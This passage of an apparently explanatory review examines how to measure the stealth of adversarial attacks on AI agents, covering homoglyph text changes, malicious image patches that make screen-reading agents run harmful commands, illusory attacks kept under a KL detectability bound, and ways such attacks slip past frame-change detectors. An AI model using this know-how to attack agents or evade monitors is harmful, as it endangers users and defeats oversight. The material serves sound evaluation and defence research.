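Two other measures are common for text. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Semantic similarity is how close two texts are in meaning, usually measured by having a language model convert each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The table applies both measures to the instruction "Export 100 files".

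| Change | Edit distance | Looks different? | Meaning for a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin x becomes Cyrillic x | 1 | No | Same |
| An invisible character added | 1 | No | Same |
| "100" becomes "900" | 1 | Yes | Very different |
| "files" becomes "documents" | 7 | Yes | Nearly the same |

A change with an edit distance of 1 can be invisible to every reader or multiply the number of files by nine. The attack in *Fact-Saboteurs* limits the total number of changes, and this limit has the same weakness because it doesn't account for which words change.

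Semantic similarity is just as poor a guide to visibility. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* treats a change as imperceptible if the new text is close to the original in looks or in meaning, so replacing "files" with "documents" counts as imperceptible, although anyone comparing the two versions would see it. A reader without the original would probably suspect nothing, but that is because the sentence is ordinary. The score may also show a change in meaning that no reader would find, if the language model that computes it mishandles the Cyrillic letter.

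Text can remain readable even when people notice that it has been changed, as with a word that has odd accents. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) replaced letters with similar-looking ones and found that people were "only mildly or not at all affected", unlike the language systems of the time.

Models newer than the 2019 systems still have this weakness. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) uses look-alike characters to stop language models from solving students' homework. It concludes that the method can fool "all modern LLMs", which is a broad claim to rest on problems from one introductory course.

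### Does a change have to go unnoticed?

Users accept many things they notice, such as advertisements, unfamiliar icons and badly compressed photographs, so a visible change can pass as one of these. But papers on hidden image perturbations tend to claim that people cannot see the change, and often support the claim only with a limit on its size.

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) studies malicious image patches, which are altered pictures in a desktop background or social media post that make an agent run a harmful command when it captures them in a screenshot. The paper allows changes of up to 25/255, a limit it justifies as "following adversarial examples literature". That is about three times the conventional 8/255, at which people in the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues already noticed 39% of changes to photographs. However, those people had just seen the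 original, which a user would not have, and fine noise may also be harder to see on a sharp screen. The patches may well go unnoticed, but following the convention does not show that they do.

Aichberger and colleagues also report an average of about 0.15% over the desktop screenshot. The patch covers about a seventh of the screen, and the researchers lowered the limit towards its corners, which brought the average limit inside it down to about 3/255. Multiplying the two gives roughly the reported figure:

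0.143 × 3/255 = 0.0017, or 0.17%

The 0.15% is therefore an average of the largest changes allowed, and it includes the six-sevenths of the screen where no change was possible. At the centre of the patch, a pixel could change by 25/255, or 9.8%, which is about 65 times the average. In the social media version, where the limit was the same across the whole picture, the average was 1.16%. Neither average is a perceptual distance. The paper reports no LPIPS or SSIM values and no test with viewers.

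The limit is also a poor guide to whether a patch works. Aichberger and colleagues computed some patches for a single screenshot and a single user request, and these worked every time on that pair. They worked in 31% to 100% of attempts when the user made a different request on the same screenshot, and never worked on screenshots with other icons or posts around the patch. Patches computed over many screenshots and requests, with the same limit and against the same agent, worked on new ones in at least 75% of attempts.

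Zhang and colleagues moved the altered picture around the page and changed its surroundings much more. On six simulated websites, the patch method and a simpler earlier attack averaged success rates of only 4% to 11%, depending on the model, while their method, Chameleon, averaged 17% to 50%. The low rates do not contradict the original results, because these tests used other models and a different harmful action, but they show how much an attack's success can depend on parts of the page that the attacker does not alter.

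Chameleon limited its changes to 32/255, which Zhang and colleagues say keeps them imperceptible. Yet when they tested random noise as a defence, they said noise of only 8/255 "noticeably degrades image quality". Both claims could be true if the computed changes blend into the picture better than random noise does. But the paper reports no test of whether people notice the changes, and it supports its claim about noise with four sample photographs.

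The defence is an example of an attack becoming less dangerous as distance increases. On the social network RedNote, adding the noise to uploaded pictures cut Chameleon's success rate against LLaVA-1.5-13B from 60.75% to 11.84%, even though random noise on top of the attack would normally move the picture further from the clean original.

Of the five studies of screen-reading agents here, only one tested its claim on people:

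| Study | Change | Reason given for thinking it would pass | Test with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | Image changes up to 25/255 | Convention | None reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Image changes up to 32/255 | Size limit | None reported |
| Yang and colleagues | Added icons | Icons come from real interfaces | None reported |
| Liu and colleagues | Two buttons swapped | Pixels come from the same screen | None reported |
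| Li and colleagues | Faint text | Nobody noticed it without a hint | 195 people |

### Where the distance is still useful

There is a good case for continuing to compute the distance when an attack depends on a hidden image perturbation. Researchers have the clean picture they started from, so they can make the comparison. A program can compare thousands of pictures in the time it takes to recruit a few volunteers. Average LPIPS values tend to rise with visibility, so a high value is a useful warning that a claim of invisibility needs checking.

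Better distance measurements would have strengthened the evaluation of both image attacks. Aichberger and colleagues could have measured the distance within the patch, at the size a user sees it, and compared it with the distance that ordinary JPEG compression produces. This would have been better evidence than a convention or an average over the whole screen, though it would not have shown that users overlook the patch.

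The distance could also help a website decide how much noise to add to uploaded pictures as a defence. SSIM was designed to judge the quality of altered photographs, and the site has every original to compare against. It could use SSIM to estimate how much quality users would lose at several noise levels, then ask people to look at the best candidates.

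## What should be measured alongside the distance, or instead of it?

The main alternative to perceptual distance is statistical detectability, meaning how well any test could tell attacked episodes from normal ones. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) limits how detectable an attack can be. The attacker replaces what the agent observes, but must keep the whole sequence of observations and actions statistically close to a normal one.

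### The KL constraint

The attacker makes the agent's return as low as possible while keeping

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(τ) · ln [P(τ) / Q(τ)] ≤ ε

Here τ is the sequence of observations and actions in one episode, P(τ) is its probability without the attack, and Q(τ) is its probability with the attack. The formula takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each sequence is without the attack than with it, and averages this over episodes without the attack.

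The KL divergence is 0 only if every sequence is equally likely with and without the attack. Any detector then raises an alarm equally often in both cases. If it gives a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes, it also flags 3% of attacked ones, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

For values above 0, Pinsker's inequality limits what any detector can achieve:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ √(KL / 2)

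With ε = 0.02, the gap between a detector's detection rate and its false-alarm rate is at most 0.1, so a detector with 3% false alarms catches at most 13% of attacked episodes. The divergence adds up over time, so an attack that contributes only 0.0001 per step reaches 0.1 after 1,000 steps, which allows a gap of up to 0.22.

*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) had already used the KL divergence for attackers who alter an agent's actions instead of its observations. It averages the divergence per step, because a lower average means the victim takes longer to detect the attack. In the standard theory of detecting changes, the delay is roughly

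delay ≈ ln(average steps between false alarms) / divergence per step

If the victim accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps, detection takes about 92 steps at a divergence of 0.1 and 920 steps at 0.01. For an attack that needs 300 steps to cause a crash, the alarm would probably come in time at 0.1 but not at 0.01.

### A one-step example

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the constraint with a one-step environment. It starts in a rare state with probability 1/3 or a common state with probability 2/3, and the agent's expected return is 1. An attacker without limits can always show the wrong state, which lowers the return to 0. But the agent then observes the rare state in two-thirds of episodes instead of one-third, which anyone keeping count will soon notice. The KL divergence between the two distributions is (1/3) · ln(1/2) + (2/3) · ln 2 = 0.23.

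An undetectable attack has to leave the frequencies of the observed states at 1/3 and 2/3. The attacker can do this by showing the common state whenever the true state is rare, and the rare state half the time when the true state is common. One set of rewards that fits the example is 2 for the right action in the rare state, 1/2 for the right action in the common state, and 0 for a wrong action.

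| True state | State shown | Share of episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Common | 1/3 | 0 |
| Common | Rare | 1/3 | 0 |
| Common | Common | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The expected return is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The agent still observes the rare state in a third of episodes, so no test of its observations can reveal the attack. A test of its rewards could, because they average 1/6 instead of 1. The constraint covers only observations and actions, so it does not hide the attack from an observer who also knows the rewards.

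### Large changes that stay plausible

For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues build a perfect illusory attack, which has a divergence of 0. The attacker first shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting state. From then on, it simulates how that false state would change in response to the agent's actions, and shows the agent the simulation.

In CartPole, for example, an agent balances a pole by moving the cart underneath it. If the pole starts out leaning left, the agent observes it leaning right and moves the cart right. The simulated pole recovers, but the real pole falls. Because the task is symmetrical, the mirrored start is as likely as the true one, and every later observation follows normally from the one before. Yet in images of the two states, the poles would lean in opposite directions, and the pixels they cover could differ by the full range from black to white.

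Sun and colleagues designed a related attack for images, SHIFT-I. It uses an image generator trained on normal episodes to produce each false frame from the false frames before it. In their driving example, the agent's car approaches a crossing with a pedestrian on it, but the agent receives frames showing the road beyond the crossing. Together, the false frames look like a real drive, but a single true frame would expose them.

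### Results with a detector and with people

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on four simulated control tasks, using a detector trained on normal episodes and set to a false alarm rate of about 3%. They compared their attacks with SA-MDP, an earlier attack that limits the size of each change but not its detectability. Each cell gives the share of episodes that the detector flagged, then the agent's return.

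| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%; −189 | 100%; −1,387 | 3.6%; −980 | 3.0%; −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2%; 500 | 100%; 9 | 3.7%; 11 | 3.1%; 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%; 2,595 | 100%; −1,644 | 0%; −241 | 2.9%; 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%; 958 | 95.6%; −761 | 1.6%; −261 | 3.1%; 679 |

SA-MDP did the most damage in every task, but the detector caught it almost every time. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore also calculate a score that counts damage only in unflagged episodes, on the assumption that the victim would respond to an alarm. In Pendulum, if SA-MDP's damage counts as 1, the ε-illusory attack's is (980 − 189) / (1,387 − 189) = 0.66. Counting only unflagged episodes lowers SA-MDP's score to 0 and the ε-illusory attack's only to about 0.64. In Hopper, the perfectly undetectable attack did much less damage, and the agent kept 71% of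 its normal return.

The detection rates are low partly because the researchers adjusted ε in each task to this detector's sensitivity, and another detector might do better. In HalfCheetah, where the detection rate was 0%, the absence of alarms would itself suggest that something had changed, because the detector would raise about 31 false alarms in 1,000 normal episodes.

Ten graduate-level students then watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and said whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. The table gives the share of videos they judged different.

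| Videos | Pendulum | CartPole | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| ε-illusory | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SA-MDP | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |

The students recognised SA-MDP but found the illusory attack no more suspicious than normal videos. The study was too small to show that the two are equally suspicious. The percentages for Pendulum and CartPole are multiples of 1/54, which fits nine people each judging six videos of each kind per task, or 108 answers per row over both tasks. The 95% confidence interval would then put illusory videos between about 14 points below and 11 points above normal ones. The true interval is wider because answers from the same person are not independent. The CartPole videos were also ten frames long, which gave people little chance to notice anything.

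### Objections to measuring detectability

The KL divergence is very hard to estimate for images. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that, with N samples of d-dimensional observations, the error of a standard estimator shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(4+d)). Halving the error therefore requires 2^((4+d)/4) times as much data. That is 4 times as much for CartPole, which has 4-dimensional observations, 38 times for HalfCheetah, which has 17-dimensional ones, and 2^1765 times for an 84 × 84 game frame.

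Even in these small tasks, the researchers used the squared difference between the observation shown and the one the normal dynamics predict as a substitute for the KL divergence. If both follow normal distributions with the same spread σ and means a distance d apart, the KL divergence is d² / (2σ²), so the substitute is reasonable in that case. Sun and colleagues consider the approach unworkable for images. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, include an illusory attack in their comparison of attacks on agents that receive images, but report no detection rates, so the results do not show whether it was hard to detect.

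A lower bound on the divergence can be enough to show that an attack is detectable. A researcher can train a classifier to distinguish attacked episodes from normal ones, then use Pinsker's inequality to calculate a lower bound from the rates at which it flags each kind. If the classifier flags 45% of attacked episodes and 5% of normal ones, the divergence is at least 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. If the classifier fails, that is much weaker evidence that the attack is undetectable, because a better classifier might succeed.

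Another objection is that someone has to know what normal looks like. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to the environment's true dynamics. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when both sides have to learn. Their agent compares the rewards and states it observes with the values it has learned to expect, and raises an alarm if the average discrepancy is too large. It can guarantee detection without false alarms only if

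Φ > 2 · (1 + γ) · ε̄

Here Φ is the smallest shift in value that the attacker's errors about the environment produce, γ is the discount factor, and ε̄ is an upper limit on the agent's own error. With γ = 0.9 and ε̄ = 0.5, Φ must exceed 1.9. As the attacker learns the environment better, Φ shrinks and the guarantee disappears unless the agent learns too. Detectability therefore depends on what a particular observer knows, which is a reason to name the observer and describe their data, but not to abandon the measurement. This dependence is a more serious problem for web agents, because normal pages change from one visit to the next.

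Finally, only a test with people can show whether they notice an attack that is detectable in principle. If the divergence is 0, no statistical test can detect the attack, and neither can people who have only the agent's observations. But a high divergence doesn't mean that people will notice the attack, since they may overlook a pattern that a program finds at once.

### Detectors for image attacks

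Sun and colleagues ran two simple detectors on Freeway, a road-crossing game. Both measure how much the picture changes from one frame to the next. One raises an alarm after three unusually large changes in a row, and the other does so when the sum of smaller excesses passes a limit. The table shows some of the results for attacks on an agent whose defence is based on an image generator. SHIFT-O is a version of SHIFT that builds each false frame from the true earlier frames.

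| Attack | LPIPS | Actions changed | Score | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinBest, 1/255 | 0.0023 | 3.7% | 30.2 | Both raised an alarm |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 0.0351 | 26.9% | 27.2 | No alarm |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 0.0741 | 22.1% | 26.8 | No alarm |
| SHIFT-O | 0.0008 | 22.8% | 21.8 | No alarm |
| SHIFT-I | 0.0175 | 51.4% | 10.6 | No alarm |

MinBest, which adds faint noise to make the agent's best action less likely, set off both detectors. The shift did not, although its LPIPS distance was 32 times larger. A constant shift moves every frame by the same amount, so it hardly affects the change between frames, while noise can vary from frame to frame. A detector that compared the edge of the road with its expected position would probably catch the shift immediately. Sun and colleagues don't report either detector's false alarm rate, so the results are hard to compare with those of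 other detectors.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its attack on Atari games against two detectors, and defines the detection rate as the share of altered frames that the detectors flag. A detector that never flags anything would have a detection rate of 0, so the false-alarm rate should be reported too.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) reports both the ℓ∞ norm and the F1 score of a detector of abnormal actions. The F1 score combines the share of attacks the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and it depends on how common attacks are. A detector that catches 80% of attacked steps and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones has an F1 score of 0.84 if half the steps are under attack, but 0.14 if only 1% are. An attacker could therefore seem stealthier by attacking less often, even if each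 attacked step were just as easy to detect.

### Plotting harm against distance

A single pair of distance and damage values gives little information about what happens at other attack strengths. Wang and colleagues compared attacks on a Pong agent that had learned an internal model of the game. Each attack could change any pixel value by up to 24/255. The impact is calculated here from the game scores, with −21 as the lowest.

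| Attack | SSIM | Score | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD (maximal action difference) | 0.864 | 7 | 0.33 |
| CIVA | 0.566 | 3 | 0.43 |
| UAP-RL, one fixed pattern | 0.344 | 18 | 0.07 |

The attack that changed the picture most, as measured by SSIM, did the least damage. Wang and colleagues report that CIVA reduced the agent's score by 86%, from 21 to 3. The agent still finished three points ahead of its opponent, so this drop was not a near-total failure. Each result is an average over only five episodes.

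A researcher can compare the efficiency of attacks by running each one at several strengths and plotting impact against distance, with a confidence interval at every point. For example, attack A might reach an impact of 0.5 at an LPIPS of 0.02 but never exceed 0.6, while attack B reaches 0.5 only at 0.05 but eventually reaches 1. Attack A is then more damaging when the change has to be small, but B can do more damage if larger changes are allowed. The plot should also include random noise at the same distances, to show how much of the damage comes from the computed pattern.

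The horizontal axis need not be a distance between images. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, plot harm against naturalness for a simulated robot arm that scratches a person's itch. Here the perturbation is a change in how the person moves. The researchers train simulated people to maximise

−R − λ · D

R is the robot's reward, and D measures how far the movements depart from the original simulated person's. At λ = 0 only the harm counts, while at high values of λ the movements have to look almost normal. Naturalness is the share of movements that a trained classifier classifies as the original person's. The natural-adversarial frontier connects the most harmful results at each level of naturalness, and a smaller area under it means the robot is more robust.

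| Robot's training | Area under the frontier | Success with the original person |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.630 | 100% |
| Varied simulated partners | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which learns a summary of different people's behaviour | 0.668 | 95% |
| Standard, then training on failures from the frontier | 0.473 | 100% |

He and colleagues write that the existing methods improved robustness, but PALM's area is larger than that of standard training. The robot with the lowest area had an advantage because it had practised on the kind of failures the test measures.

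They also checked the frontier with people in virtual reality. Eight newcomers used the robot normally, and one researcher deliberately tried to make it fail. None of them caused more harm than the frontier predicted at the same naturalness. In a separate test, 15 people compared movements with similar naturalness scores and found no large difference in how natural they were.

The plot is only as reliable as its measure of naturalness. The classifier was trained on a simulated person, and it classifies each moment separately, so it can miss a sequence of normal postures in an odd order. LPIPS computed frame by frame can miss the same thing.

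### Testing people and finding the worst spot

The most direct way to test a claim that people can't see a change is to run a same-or-different test, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues used, on the agent's own frames. The result to report is how much more often people answer "different" for altered pairs than for identical ones, with a confidence interval.

Researchers should also decide in advance how much more often people can call perturbed pairs different than identical pairs before the perturbation counts as visible. If people call about 5% of identical pairs different, measuring the gap between the two rates to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 400 answers for each kind of pair. Those answers should come from many people and cover many frames, since 400 answers from four people would mostly show what those four can see.

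LPIPS computes a distance at every position in the images before averaging, so researchers can report the largest local value with almost no extra computation. They could divide each frame into windows about the size of the smallest object that matters, such as a ball or a button, and report the highest window average. This maximum tends to rise with the number of windows and frames, so they also need to compute it for a harmless change, such as re-saving the image, for comparison.

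### Outcomes that the return leaves out

Measuring the drop in return can miss the most important harm. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies attackers who try to cause safety violations while keeping the loss of reward below what the operator tolerates. A monitor that tracks only reward would not flag such an attack. Evaluations should count the events the operator wants to prevent, such as collisions or unauthorised payments. They should also measure how often attacks succeed at the earlier stages between a changed output and its consequence.

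### A worked report

Suppose a camera-guided cart carries parcels through a warehouse where people walk. An attacker alters 20 of the 1,000 frames in each episode to hide someone in the cart's path. Researchers run 500 episodes with the attack and 500 without it. They also show pairs of frames to 400 people. Half compare an original frame with its altered version, and half compare two identical frames. All the numbers are invented.

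| Measurement | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mean LPIPS of altered frames | 0.004, against 0.006 for saving the frame again as a JPEG | The average change is small by this measure |
| Highest local LPIPS | 0.31, against 0.05 for the JPEG | The change is concentrated in one place, so the low mean is weak evidence that it is invisible |
| People who answered "different" | 26 of 200, against 10 of 200 for identical pairs | Some people notice the change when they compare frames |
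| Episodes flagged by a detector | 45 of 500, against 15 of 500 without the attack | This detector misses most attacks |
| Alarms before a collision | 4 of 60 | The detector seldom gives a useful warning |
| Parcels delivered | 2% fewer | A manager who tracks only deliveries would probably miss the attack |
| Episodes with a collision | 60 of 500, against 1 of 500 without the attack | The attack causes serious harm |
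| Collisions with random noise at the same mean LPIPS | 2 of 500 | The harm comes from what the attacker changed, not from a slightly worse picture |

The difference in the human test is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 14. If the researchers had set 5 points as their limit for calling a change invisible, they could not call this one invisible. They also could not say that a guard watching the camera feed would notice it, because the guard has no original frame to compare it with.

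A manager could detect the attack by counting collisions, though not by counting parcels. Suppose the manager stops the carts once two episodes in a batch of 20 have had collisions. With the attack, 71% of batches would reach that limit, compared with less than 0.1% without it, but by then there would already have been at least two collisions.
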